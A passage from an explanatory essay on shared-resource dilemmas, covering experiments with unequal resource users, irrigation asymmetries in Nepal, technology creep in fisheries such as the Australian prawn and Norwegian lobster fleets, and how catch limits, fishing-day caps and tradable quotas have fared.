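| No restraint | 20 | 10 | 38 | 9 | 94 |
| Everyone takes 4 units less | 16 | 6 | 47 | 2 | 99 |
| Everyone cuts by the same fraction | 14.7 | 7.3 | 44 | 11 | 108 |
| Only the strong cut back | 12 | 10 | 34 | 25 | 118 |

All three agreements spare the same 16 units. If everyone cuts by the same number of units, the weak players end up worse off than with no agreement. If only the strong players cut back, the group earns the most, but each strong player loses 4 points. If everyone cuts by the same fraction, everyone ends up better off than before, but the group earns 10 points less than under the best arrangement. Four identical players would not have this disagreement, because taking equal amounts, making equal cuts and cutting by equal fractions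 would all give the same result.

A tax can avoid the argument. Brent and colleagues tried two and paid the revenue back to the four players in equal parts. One charged for every unit at a rate equal to the harm it does to the others. The other charged only for units above the group's optimum. Both reduced extraction, raised the group's earnings and narrowed the gap between strong and weak players. The charge on every unit worked better and is also more equal. For example, if a charge of 3 points a unit brings the strong players down to 12 units, the strong pay 36 points, the weak pay 30, and each gets 33 back. The strong then end up with 31 points and the weak with 28. A tax on excess units collects nothing once players stop exceeding the optimum, so the split stays at 34 to 25. Strong players would presumably not vote for either tax, because they earn less under both than the 38 points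 they get when nobody holds back.

The researchers also varied whether players could see each other's decisions and earnings. Visibility made free riding easier when there was no tax and had no significant effect when there was one. Seeing a neighbour take 20 units and earn four times as much gives a player little reason to hold back. Monitoring may therefore need to come with consequences to protect a resource.

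### What talking achieves

Players who can talk can settle on a division for themselves. Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, tested whether this still works when users differ. Identical users who talk can agree on a total and then split it equally. Unequal users can agree on a total just as easily but may fight over the shares, which can cause self-government to fail. The experimenters assigned unequal endowments at random or by auction, and in a further treatment players did not have full information about one another's endowments. Communication improved outcomes even among unequal users. According to Wakamatsu and Managi (2022), in *Communication and heterogeneity in a commons dilemma*, most later experiments found the same, though in at least one public goods experiment communication hindered cooperation when players differed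 in both endowments and payoffs.

Wakamatsu and Managi tested a more one-sided inequality. Four people upstream share a resource, and whatever they take reduces what four people downstream can get from their own shared resource. The downstream players' choices don't affect anyone upstream. The upstream players go first, and the downstream players see the result before choosing. The 176 students, at Kyushu University in Japan, played either in these groups of eight or in groups of four with nobody downstream. They made eight decisions without communication and then eight more, most of them with some form of it.

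Without communication, upstream players took about as much as selfish players would, 10 of a possible 14 tokens. Those who knew they were harming people downstream did not take noticeably less than those with nobody downstream. Once players could chat, they took much less, but the amount rose gradually toward the end. In the last rounds, players had less time to chat (one minute, down from four) and no future to protect, so it is hard to say which of these weakened the agreement. It made no clear difference whether upstream players chatted only among themselves or also with downstream players. Letting people send one of two ready-made messages, such as a request to bring the investment down, had very little effect. A weaker group that can only complain seems to achieve little, which fits with the result that upstream users respond to each other and not to the people they harm.

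The resource doesn't regrow or shrink from one round to the next in any of these games. Cox and colleagues' game has only one round, and the others start every round afresh, so a group that overuses the resource in round 3 has no less of it in round 4. The games are therefore good evidence about restraint and how users divide the takings, but not about how long a stock would last. If a real lake were emptying, its users might learn to hold back, or they might just as well become frightened and take what they could while there was something left.

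### Farmers who need each other

Outside the laboratory, farmers near the head of an irrigation canal get water first, and farmers at the tail get what is left. Schlager and Blomquist (1998), in *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users*, point out that farmers at the head may overuse the water and skip their share of canal maintenance. Judging by the Kyushu experiment, farmers at the tail should get very little water.

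In their 1993 article *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner use irrigation systems in Nepal to argue that farmers at the head of a canal need the labour of farmers at the tail, which gives them a reason to share the water. Many of these canals begin at a simple dam of stones, mud and branches, which floods damage every year, and clearing the channel also takes a lot of labour. If farmers at the tail get too little water, they have no reason to help with this work.

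A made-up example shows how this limits the head farmers. Suppose the canal delivers water worth 100 when both halves of the village work on it, and 50 when the head farmers work alone. Each half values its own work at 20. The tail farmers will keep working as long as their water is worth at least 20. If they stop, the head farmers get only 50, so the head farmers gain from the tail farmers' work as long as the tail farmers' share is less than 50. Any deal that gives the tail farmers between 20 and 50 is therefore better for both sides than a breakdown. Bargaining determines the split within that range, and the head farmers may well do better in it, but they will still leave the tail farmers enough to keep them working.

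Now suppose that an aid agency replaces the stone dam with a concrete one, and the head farmers can maintain the whole system without the tail farmers' labour. The canal still carries water worth 100, so the head farmers can let the water run out before it reaches the tail and be no worse off. Ostrom and Gardner found signs of this in the Nepali data, where canals with permanent headworks tended to deliver water less evenly between head and tail. A better dam gave nobody a larger share of the water directly, but it widened the gap because the head farmers no longer needed the tail farmers' help.

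Self-interest can be enough to make upstream farmers leave water for those downstream, if they notice what they stand to lose. *Head-enders as Stationary Bandits in Asymmetric Commons* (2011), by Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, describes experiments in a laboratory in Arizona and in villages in Thailand and Colombia. Participants decided how much to invest in shared infrastructure, then how much water to take. Upstream participants took more than an equal share. When their share became very large, downstream participants revolted, and the successful groups were those whose upstream players restrained themselves. Downstream players could withhold investment that upstream players wanted, whereas the players facing a king had nothing comparable to withhold.

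A skipper with a better fish finder needs nothing from his neighbours except that they catch less, so they have no help to withhold from him. Some communities create the missing dependence through rules. On many Swiss alpine pastures, for example, each farmer owes communal upkeep work in proportion to the number of animals he grazes there.

### Inequality in real villages

Field studies of local commons have reached different conclusions about whether inequality is harmful. *The Contested Role of Heterogeneity in Collective Action* (Varughese and Ostrom, 2001) compared 18 groups of forest users in Nepal whose members differed in wealth, distance from the forest and social background. None of these differences strongly predicted how well a group acted together. Groups with large differences had often designed their rules around them, for instance by giving members who lived far away a different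 form of membership. But with only 18 groups, and so many other differences between forests, a modest effect of wealth would be hard to detect.

Studies of irrigation more often find that inequality does harm. In *Irrigation and Cooperation*, the economist Pranab Bardhan (2000) compared 48 irrigation communities in Tamil Nadu, south India, and found that channels were generally in worse repair where landholdings were less equal. He also found some evidence of the U-shape that his model with Dayton-Johnson predicts, with cooperation weakest at middling inequality, but it was less robust than the evidence that cooperation declines overall as inequality rises. A U-shape is hard to establish because it requires data from villages at both extremes, and the most unequal villages probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

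Two experiments in African farming communities, both of which Milam and Monaco summarise, also point toward harm, though the second had mixed results. Hayo and Vollan found less cooperation in Namibia and South Africa where wealth was more unequal. In rural Tanzania, Lecoutere and colleagues asked villagers to share water. Low-status men and women divided it equally with others, while high-status men kept more for themselves and high-status women gave more away. A strong position seems to widen what people can do without determining what they want to do, and this also fits the behaviour of the kings.

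The kind of inequality probably explains part of the disagreement, because wealth is not the same as an advantage in extraction. A rich household near a Nepali forest may burn bottled gas and leave the firewood alone. A large landowner on a canal may have the most to gain from its upkeep, which was Olson's point about members with a large stake. A farmer at the head of the canal does have an extraction advantage, because his position lets him take water whatever he owns. Studies that measure only the distribution of land don't distinguish these cases, so they could easily find harm in one place and none in another.

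It also matters whether users can find work elsewhere. In Bardhan's villages, cooperation was weaker where farmers had closer connections to towns. Outside work protected the fish on the lake with free entry, but a farmer who finds work in town also stops clearing the channel, and those who stay have to replace his labour. Outside work therefore helps resources that mainly need people to take less, as most fish stocks do, and harms those that mainly need people to look after them, as most canals do. Fish stocks fall into the second group where the fishers do the monitoring themselves.

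Bardhan's farmers were also less satisfied with the sharing of water, and less likely to believe that others obeyed the rules, when they thought the village elite had written them. This is a correlation, and elites may well write the rules in villages that already have trouble. Still, it fits the laboratory results, in which groups often know what total they should aim for but can't agree on who gives up what. Schlager and Blomquist conclude that working rules deal with differences among users by keeping them apart, making them work together, or removing some of them. Users don't have to agree on a fair division if they are kept apart, for example by reserving an inshore zone for small boats, or if some of them are removed. The strong skipper on Gordon's lake chose removal, and he did not need anyone's consent.

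## How has better technology changed fishing pressure over time?

A skipper who buys better equipment rarely keeps the advantage for long. Other skippers buy the same equipment, then something newer comes on sale, and after a few decades every boat in the harbour takes a larger share of the stock in a day than any boat did before. Fisheries scientists call this gradual rise in catchability technology creep, or effort creep. Harbour records usually miss it because they log boats and days at sea but not equipment such as satellite receivers.

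### One device in one fleet

Trawler owners in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, which covers several thousand kilometres of tropical coast, began installing GPS receivers in 1988. They later added plotters, which draw and save the boat's track on an electronic chart. *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power* (Robins, Wang and Die, 1998) used commercial tiger prawn catches to measure how much this equipment helped. Fishing power is a boat's catchability, or effectiveness at catching prawns, relative to a standard boat. The 1998 model compared boats working the same area in the same month, which faced roughly the same number of prawns, and allowed for differences in boat length and net size.

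Boats with GPS alone had 4% more fishing power than boats without it. Adding a plotter raised the advantage to 7% in the skipper's first year of using one, 9% in the second and 12% from the third year on. Five of the 12 percentage points therefore came after the first year, as skippers learned to use the plotter and their charts filled up. In the project report, Robins explains the gain partly from interviews with skippers and owners. Skippers who found prawns could now trawl the same strip repeatedly until the prawns thinned out, work close to reefs that used to tear nets, and return to the same spot the next season.

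GPS spread quickly among the trawlers, from 8% of them in 1988 to 31% in 1989 and 99% by 1992. Over those years, the fleet's average gain in fishing power rose from 0.5% to 9.6% and was heading for 12%, which is like adding 15 boats to the fleet of 126. The capability gap between trawlers therefore lasted only about four years, and satellite coverage was patchy for the first two. After that, trawlers differed only by the few percentage points between new and experienced plotter users, but the extra pressure on the prawns remained.

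Even the estimate of a 12% gain from GPS and plotters is probably too low. Robins points out that trawlers without GPS could follow trawlers that had it, which would understate the difference between the two groups. The fishers' own estimates ranged from 5% to 75%, mostly between 10% and 40%, but they may well have misremembered gains from better nets as gains from the plotter. The fleet's fishing power had already been rising by about 5% a year before 1987, through longer nets and stronger engines. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) updated the figures for the Australian regulator.

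### Why most measurements come out low

A comparison like this one needs records of which boats installed which devices and when, and few fleets keep them. It also needs some boats without the device, so it is impossible if everyone buys one in the same season. Small improvements never enter the records. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, interviewed French, Danish and Basque fishers about their gear and concluded that things the authorities do not normally record, such as crew size or the number of net drums, may affect catch rates substantially.

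Where equipment records are missing, analysts can look at fleet turnover instead. They make two estimates of the trend in catch per unit of effort (CPUE, for example catch per day or per hook), one treating all boats as identical and one giving each boat its own fixed catchability. If new boats consistently outfish the ones that leave, the two trends diverge, and the gap between them is the creep due to turnover. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024), a review for the commissions that manage tuna, reports results for Japanese longliners, which set lines carrying thousands of baited hooks. In the western Pacific from 1980 to 1998, turnover raised their catchability by about 0.7% a year for bigeye tuna and 0.8% for yellowfin. This method misses whatever a boat gains during its working life, so it would have found almost none of the GPS effect in the prawn fleet, where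 existing trawlers fitted the new equipment. Hoyle thinks turnover probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement.

Analysts would do better to compare catch rates with an independent measure of the stock, such as a research survey that uses the same gear every year. If the fleet's catch per day holds steady while the survey's catch halves, the fleet's catchability has doubled, whatever the cause. Tuna have no such surveys, so the nearest substitute is to compare one kind of boat with another. In an Indian Ocean analysis that Hoyle describes, the catchability of purse seiners, which close a large net around a whole school, rose relative to that of longliners by 1.25% a year for yellowfin and 4.1% a year for bigeye. The longliners were improving too, so these figures measure only the difference between the two.

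### How fast boats improve

Eigaard and colleagues, in a 2014 review cited by Hoyle, found that catchability rose by an average of 3.2% a year. Palomares and Pauly (2019) collected 51 estimates, most of them between 2% and 4%. Their average was 2% a year, according to a University of British Columbia announcement of the results. A fleet's fishing power doubles in 35 years at 2% a year and in 22 years at 3.2%.

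Palomares and Pauly also found that the longer a study's period, the lower its estimate, and they fitted an equation to the pattern:

annual creep (%) = 13.8 × (years covered)^−0.511

Estimates of technological creep, the yearly rise in fishing power from better technology, are lower in longer studies, falling from about 4.3% a year for a ten-year study to 1.9% for fifty years and 1.3% for a century. One proposed explanation is that scientists tend to measure creep when an important technology has just arrived. For example, GPS raised one prawn fleet's fishing power by about 2.2% a year between 1988 and 1992, but it could never add more than about 12% in total, which is less than 0.6% a year over twenty years. Extending the 1988–1992 rate into the future would badly overstate the effect of GPS.

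Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep*, think the error can be in the opposite direction. Hoyle summarises their argument: long studies tend to leave out equipment that owners add to existing boats and the slow build-up of knowledge, so part of the decline in the equation comes from the methods rather than the boats. Both objections are plausible, and pooling more studies of the same kind would not settle how much weight each deserves.

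In *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends*, Galbraith, Carozza and Bianchi (2017) simulated the world's fisheries under open access, rather than studying individual fleets, to see which changes could reproduce the growth of the global catch in the twentieth century. Changes in fish prices or costs alone could not. They tried catchability growth of 2%, 5% and 8% a year, and 5% fitted best. Some of that growth comes from fishers switching to more powerful methods, which studies of a single method leave out.

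A single average also hides large differences between kinds of fishing. Estimates for purse seiners in the Pacific run from 3% to 6% a year. For longliners, Hoyle suggests testing total rates between 1% and 3%. Purse seiners spend most of their effort finding fish, and crews now set out floating objects that attract tuna and that transmit by satellite how many are underneath. Across industry, technologies with many separate parts improve faster, and the fastest-improving ones nearly always depend on software.

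Technological creep differs just as widely between large and small boats. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* (Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it averaged 3.5% a year overall, 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. The paper measures effort as engine power times days at sea, so these rates are in addition to any growth in engine power. Compounded from 1949 to 2017, a 1.4% rate multiplies fishing power by 2.6 and a 5% rate by 28. Small boats may have improved faster because they started further behind. Because the rates vary so much, the global average is an unreliable estimate for any one fleet.

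Some factors lower catchability, the share of a fish stock caught per unit of fishing effort. Fish learn to avoid hooks, the boldest are caught first, and owners sometimes replace skilled crews with cheaper ones. Hoyle still considers zero creep, meaning no net rise in catchability over time, "rarely plausible", because it implies that a longliner using 1970s techniques would catch as much today as a modern one.

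### Twenty years of creep on the lake

Technology that improves by a few percent a year can wipe out a stock even if fishing effort stays the same. Suppose the five skippers on the lake keep to 40 days each, which gave the maximum sustainable yield of 10 tonnes from a stock of 50, and their boats improve by 3.2% a year. After 20 years q has grown by a factor of 1.032²⁰, or 1.88, so the same 200 boat-days exert 88% more pressure. The formula from the first section, X = K(1 − qE/r), then gives a long-run stock of 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.88/0.4), or about 6 tonnes. After 22 years q has doubled and the long-run stock is zero.

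The stock takes time to fall, so the lake still holds 24 tonnes in year 20.

| Year | Fishing pressure (start = 1) | Stock that year (tonnes) | Catch per boat-day (kg) | Long-run stock if boats stop improving (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 47 | 55 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 41 | 56 | 31 |
| 15 | 1.60 | 33 | 52 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 24 | 45 | 6 |

To keep the stock at 50, the skippers would have had to cut their combined fishing days a little every year, from 200 to about 107.

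The result depends heavily on the rate. The long-run stock after 20 years is 26 tonnes at 2% a year and 34 tonnes at 1.4%. At 5%, no stock can survive 200 boat-days a year. The result also assumes that skippers go out whatever they earn. With the fishing costs from Gordon's model, boats would start staying ashore once the stock approached 27 tonnes.

### Why the catch can look healthy

Scientists who have no survey usually judge a stock by catch per unit of effort. The catch equation gives C/E = qX, so the catch per day rises and falls with the stock as long as catchability, q, stays the same. Technological creep raises q, so the catch per day can rise while the stock shrinks. For more than fifteen years the lake's skippers catch more per day than when they started. In year 10 a manager who trusted the catch per day would think the stock had grown by 11%, when it had shrunk by 19%. Even in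 year 20, with more than half the fish gone, the catch per day is down by only a tenth. If the boats then stopped improving but kept fishing, the catch per day would fall from 45 kilograms towards 11, a late sign of the stock's decline.

The same thing happened to the Norwegian lobster fishery. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) had catch records going back to 1928 and measured how much the traps had improved since then in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*. They interviewed people about which traps fishers used in each period, then fished with the four main types side by side. Adjusted for depth and location, the catch was 0.22 lobsters per haul with the oldest type and 0.88 with the newest. Most of the improvement came in the 1980s, when fishers switched to traps with a second chamber that is hard to escape from.

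Lobster numbers appeared to have risen by 8% between 1980 and 2019, but after a correction for the new traps, they had fallen by 57%. The difference implies that catching power crept up by about 2.4% a year, close to the 2.1% that Palomares and Pauly's equation gives for a period of that length. The 2.4% is probably an underestimate, because Kleiven and colleagues could not account for better engines, GPS, echo-sounders or trap haulers. The new traps also had wider entrances, which let in large lobsters that the old traps had kept out, so the average size of the lobsters caught increased for decades while the population shrank.

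Tuna assessments are vulnerable to the same mistake. In a test for the 2022 assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye, assuming 1% creep a year in the longline data lowered the estimated stock from 27% to 17% of its unfished level. Yet nearly all the final assessments of tropical tuna that Hoyle checked assumed no longline creep. Hoyle thinks one barrier to correcting for creep is the awareness that any correction makes the stocks look worse.

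### Northern cod

Newfoundland's northern cod is the best-known case of a fleet that kept catching fish at a good rate while its stock collapsed. Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992. Technological creep, the gradual increase in fishing power from better equipment, was only part of the cause, and probably the smaller part.

Catch per day can also stay high because of what fisheries scientists call hyperstability. If fish bunch together as their numbers fall, a boat that finds a bunch still fills its net. The usual formula is C/E = aXᵇ, where C/E is the catch per day, X is the size of the stock and b is below 1. If b is 0.5, a stock can fall by three quarters while the catch per day only halves. Creep raises a and bunching lowers b, so bunching would mislead even a fleet that had never bought new equipment.

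Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, used research survey tows to trace changes in cod density. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% to 97%, and medium catches nearly vanished. But about 1.5% of tows kept bringing up more than 500 kilograms until 1992, when these dense patches disappeared too. Until then, the cod had been thinning out almost everywhere except where trawlers would most want to fish.

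Technology still matters here, since only about one survey tow in 65 hit a dense patch, and a boat fishing at random would hardly ever have found one. A trawler that could search for the patches and return to them would have found them regularly, so better electronics and bunching probably reinforced each other. Nobody in this literature has separated the two effects for the offshore trawlers, so the lobster fishery is much stronger evidence about creep.

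*Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* describes a different experience among inshore fishers, whose traps and nets stay in one place. They reported that over the 12 years before the closure their catch rates fell by 40% with traps and 75% with gillnets, even though they were using larger traps, finer mesh and longer soak times, all forms of creep. These changes presumably reduced the decline in catch rates without hiding it, and the inshore catch rates would have been a better guide to the stock than the trawlers'. Unreported inshore catches may also have trebled by the end, so the official catch figures understated what the stock was losing.

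Researchers disagree about where the remaining cod went and why. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) argue in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod* that many cod moved south as the climate and their main prey, capelin, changed, and as decades of fishing altered their behaviour. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s matched northern fish in vertebral count, slow growth and capacity to make natural antifreeze. The move brought them within reach of Canadian and foreign fleets. Survey figures and catches in the south both rose while the stock as a whole declined, so a survey that covers only part of a stock's range can mislead as badly as catch per day. Hutchings, however, found no southward shift.

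Their disagreement matters more for assigning blame than for the lesson about catch rates, because in both accounts the fish became easier to catch as they became scarcer. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) report that careful analysts had concluded that overfishing alone best explains the collapse, though cold water may have contributed by concentrating the cod. Others point to poor breeding years and slow growth in the 1980s. A stock that is breeding poorly cannot support the catch it did before, so a misleading catch rate would have been more dangerous in those years, whatever started the decline.

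### Who gained and who lost

Almost everyone in the prawn fleet could afford the new device, and the early buyers lost their lead within a few years. In other fisheries, some fishers have been at a disadvantage for longer. The least effective boats often leave, which is one reason fleet turnover raises average catchability. Their departure appears as progress in the statistics.

Global catch figures do not show industrial fleets squeezing out small-scale ones. *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported* estimates that small-scale commercial catches rose from about 8 million tonnes a year in the early 1950s to 22 million in 2010, while industrial catches fell from 87 million to 73 million between 2000 and 2010. This fits Rousseau and colleagues' finding that technological creep is faster among small boats. But many more people are now fishing,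 so a larger total catch does not mean that each fisher is better off. Rousseau, Watson and colleagues' *Evolution of Global Marine Fishing Fleets and the Response of Fished Resources* (2019) estimates that the world's fleet grew from 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015. According to Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now but its harder to catch fish* (2019), the same research found that catch per unit of effort rose somewhat in Europe and North America between 2000 and 2015 but dropped sharply in Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and Latin America.

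*Reconstructing the spatial and temporal dynamics of Ecuador's artisanal small-scale fisheries*, which relies on fishers' own accounts, describes industrial boats coming close to shore and leaving fewer fish there for the small boats. In the 1990s, fuel subsidies and better vessels let small-scale fishers go beyond the continental shelf to stocks that nobody had yet depleted. This kept them fishing, but they had to make longer trips and switch to other species. A fisher without a boat fit for the open sea would have stayed with whatever the industrial boats left. The better-equipped fleet therefore gained partly by leaving fewer fish for the small boats, and partly by catching fish further offshore that had been out of everybody's reach.

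On the Norwegian coast, official lobster landings fell from 515 tonnes in 1928 to 41 in 2019, and commercial lobster fishing is no longer profitable. Amateurs accounted for about two thirds of the effort and the catch in 2008. Kleiven and colleagues point out that amateurs can keep buying better traps even when few lobsters are left, because they do not need the catch to cover the cost.

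## Which fishery rules held up as boats improved?

A fleet that improves by a few percent a year will eventually outfish its stock unless something limits it. Input controls limit the means of fishing, such as the number of boats, their engine power or their days at sea. Output controls limit how much fish the boats take, usually through a total allowable catch, a yearly limit for the whole stock.

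On the lake, a cap of 200 boat-days stops protecting the fish once every boat's catchability doubles. If a rule caps the catch at 10 tonnes instead, the boats land that amount in 100 boat-days, and the lake still holds 50 tonnes. Better boats then make fishing cheaper without reducing the stock.

A fixed limit of 10 tonnes is also risky because it equals the most the lake can regrow in a year. If a cold spring cuts the stock to 45 tonnes, the lake regrows 9.9 tonnes, the boats still take 10, and the stock falls a little faster every year. Managers therefore usually set the limit as a fraction of the stock. If the fraction is a fifth, a stock of 45 tonnes gives a limit of 9 and the lake recovers. But to set this limit, managers need to know the size of the stock.

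### How creep gets into a catch limit

Suppose the manager has no survey and judges the stock by the catch per boat-day, without correcting for the boats' catching power growing 3.2% a year. In year 10 he thinks the lake holds 56 tonnes and allows a catch of 11 tonnes, but it really holds 41 tonnes, which regrow by less than 10 tonnes that year.

The manager estimates the stock as qX/0.001, the catch per boat-day divided by the old catchability. The quota is a fifth of that, 200qX, which is exactly what 200 boat-days would catch. The quota therefore follows the same path as the cap on days, and the lake is down to 24 tonnes in year 20. A catch limit that relies entirely on uncorrected catch rates has the same effect as a cap on days.

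Fisheries scientist Ole Eigaard pointed out in his thesis, *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (2010), that creep also affects catch limits if the stock assessments behind them rely on catch rates. Most assessments also use other evidence, such as surveys and the ages of landed fish, so creep distorts them less. The tuna assessments that assumed no longline creep were more vulnerable to this error than most.

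### Europe's engines and the Pacific's days

The European Union has used both kinds of control. It set catch limits for individual stocks, and it paid owners to scrap boats so that the fleet's total tonnage and engine power would shrink. To estimate what this had achieved, the European Commission assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining boats became 3% more efficient every year. On that assumption, the fleet's real catching power had kept growing since 1992. At that rate, engine power would have to fall by 36% over 15 years just to keep catching power level.

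Scrapping boats also cut fishing power by a smaller share than it cut the number of boats. The boats that left were often the oldest and least effective, and some were about to stop fishing anyway. The remaining boats could improve in ways the rules did not count. For example, with the same engine, a trawler can sweep a path about a third wider by towing two nets side by side instead of one.

A cap on fishing days can even speed up improvements in boats, because it gives owners a reason to invest in boats that catch more per day. When the Faroe Islands switched from catch quotas to effort limits, the pair trawlers' saithe catch per day rose by 50%, according to research that Eigaard cites. Owners had replaced old boats with modern ones of the same official capacity that could tow faster and for longer.

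The best-known cap on fishing days is the vessel-day scheme for tuna purse seiners in the western Pacific, run by a group of island states called the Parties to the Nauru Agreement. The states allow about 45,000 fishing days a year, divide them among themselves, and sell them to mostly foreign fleets for at least $8,000 each. A boat over 80 metres long uses up one and a half days for every day it fishes, which corrects for the capability gap due to size but not for better sonar or satellite-linked floats. If purse seiners improve by 3% to 6% a year, the range reported for the Pacific, then after ten years 45,000 days will be equivalent to 60,000 to 81,000 days at the original efficiency.

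Still, skipjack, the main catch, stood at about half its unfished level in the 2022 assessment. The states started with a healthy stock, and they have a reason to limit fishing days because scarcity raises the price, which makes them a little like the sole owner of Gordon's lake. Their yearly access income rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million within a decade. States with few boats of their own earned this from some of the world's strongest fleets because they controlled the water. The cap on days seems to have lasted better as a way of dividing the gains than it is likely to as a way of protecting the fish.

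### Can rules keep pace for a century?

Even a limit that is corrected for technology creep every year has to be enforced, and boats have a growing reason to break it. In *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) simulated the world's fisheries to 2100 to see how strict rules would have to be. Their model divides the ocean into a grid, calculates the growth of fish in three size groups from sea temperature and plankton production, and assigns boats to areas where fishing is profitable. Fish prices and the cost of fishing effort stay constant, and catchability rises by 5% a year everywhere.

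The model represents rules with one number, S, the strength of enforcement. Each year fishing effort moves partly in response to profit, with weight e^(−S), and partly towards the regulators' target, with the remaining weight. At S = 0 there are no rules. At S = 3, which the researchers call weak regulation, profit has 5% of the influence it would have under open access. At S = 10, which they call strong, it has less than 0.01%. The regulators aim for the maximum sustainable yield, know exactly how much boats have improved, and step in once the catch in an area has fallen to 75% of its peak.

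With no rules, the world catch falls by 60% from its early-2000s peak by mid-century. With strong rules, it levels off at about 150 million tonnes a year by 2050. Weak rules look nearly as good until about then, but by 2100 the catch has fallen to 50 million tonnes and less than 3% of the original weight of fish remains. For decades before that, catches hold steady and profits stay high while the stocks shrink, much as the lake's skippers saw good daily catches from a declining stock.

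Five percent of the profit motive is enough to cause this because the motive keeps growing. At 5% a year, a boat in 2100 has about fifty times the catchability of a boat in 2020, so it can profit from very sparse fish. Scherrer and Galbraith compare this to the Red Queen's race, where you have to keep running to stay in place. Even under strong rules, fish stocks start to fall in the last decades of the century. If catchability stops rising in 2020, though, strong rules produce only about 30% more catch in 2100 than no rules, and weak rules do almost as well as strong ones.

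Most direct estimates of creep are lower than 5%. A slower rate would postpone the losses under weak rules, but would not prevent them if enforcement stayed the same. Constant enforcement is doubtful, though, because real agencies tighten rules when things go wrong and get better equipment. S = 10 is also realistic, since the model matches Alaska's fisheries at that value. Strict quotas there have, since the late 1980s, held fishing pressure at roughly 30% of the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, while the boats kept improving.

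### The race to fish

A total catch limit protects the stock but doesn't guarantee any boat a share of the catch. If the lake has a limit of 10 tonnes and one boat has twice the catchability of the other four, it lands 3.3 tonnes and each of the others lands 1.7. The others then buy the same equipment to win back their share. Every boat lands 2 tonnes again, but each has a fish finder to pay for and the season is half as long as it was before any boat upgraded, so competition for the catch has used up the gains from better technology.

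By the early 1990s the race for halibut off Alaska had cut the season to a few 24-hour openings a year. In 1995 the authorities gave each eligible boat owner a quota for a fixed share of the total catch, and the season now lasts about eight months. Because nobody else can take an owner's share, a slower boat can wait for good weather without losing fish to faster ones.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith's 2017 paper, *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested that claim across 39 US fisheries that had adopted individual quotas or similar shares. It matched each with a comparable fishery that had not, and compared the pairs before and after the change. Fishing seasons became longer under the new rules. The matching makes this fairly strong evidence that shares slow the race, but the study provides little evidence about the number of fish.

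The best-known evidence on stocks comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008). The paper used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had individual transferable quotas by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, the share of collapsed fisheries was about half as large among those with individual quotas as among the rest.

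Governments may well have given individual quotas to fisheries that were already valuable, well studied and well policed, which could explain their better results. Costello and colleagues still found a difference when they compared fisheries in the same ecosystems and with related species, but this cannot rule out differences in how seriously governments take their fisheries. Individual quotas also come with a total catch limit, so the benefit may come from the limit. In a 2010 study of North American fisheries that supports this explanation, Timothy Essington found that catches and fishing pressure became steadier after the change to shares, without a clear rise in the stocks. It seems likely that the total limit protects the fish and that individual shares make the limit easier to accept, which may be why governments keep it.

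### Who ends up with the quota

Suppose the lake has a catch limit of 7.5 tonnes a year, which keeps the stock at 75, and each of the five skippers holds a quota of 1.5 tonnes. With the prices and costs from Gordon's model, an ordinary boat makes a profit of 0.33 per tonne. A boat with double the catchability makes 0.67, so its owner can lease the others' quota at 0.5 per tonne and both sides gain. He then catches all 7.5 tonnes and earns 2.0 a year, compared with 1.0 from fishing only his own quota. Each of the others earns 0.75 from leasing, compared with 0.5 from fishing.

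The strong skipper takes the whole catch here, as he did under open access, but now he has to pay for it. How much the others get depends entirely on who held the quota at the start. Crew members, who usually receive no quota, lose their jobs and collect no rent, and a skipper who sells his quota leaves none for the next generation in the village. A bigger gap speeds this up. With ten times the ordinary catchability, the strong skipper could pay up to 0.93 a tonne, and hardly any other skipper would have a reason to keep fishing.

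Iceland, which put most of its fisheries under transferable quotas by the early 1990s, is the usual example of quota concentration. Within a few years, the anthropologists Gísli Pálsson and Agnar Helgason found that the largest companies held a growing share of the quota and many small holders had left. The public began calling the winners "quota kings". Some countries now cap how much quota one company may hold, which slows concentration but gives up some of the savings from letting the boats with the lowest costs do the fishing.

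### Fees and quotas in the laboratory

*Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons* (Ambec, Garapin and colleagues, 2009) tested several rules on the same 128 students in Grenoble, who played in groups of eight. Each player had four units to invest, either in a shared resource or outside it. Each unit in the resource earned 230 − 3X points, where X was the group's total investment in it. Each unit outside earned 90 points for half of the players and 120 for the other half. The players who earned 90 outside gained most from the resource, like skippers with no other trade.

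Selfish players would invest all 32 units in the resource. Three rules were designed to halve that. One gave each player a fixed quota of two units, and another gave the same quota but let players trade it at a set price. The third charged a flat 154 points for using the resource and paid 154 to anyone who stayed out. In theory, all three would leave every player better off than with no rule.

| Rule | Group's average use (target 16) | Average points per player | How often players with poor outside prospects did better than with no rule |
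|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 28.6 | 557.5 | – |
| Fixed quota | 14.9 | 568.4 | 33.5% |
| Tradable quota | 15.2 | 583.4 | 53.3% |
| Fee and subsidy | 15.3 | 583.7 | 51.1% |

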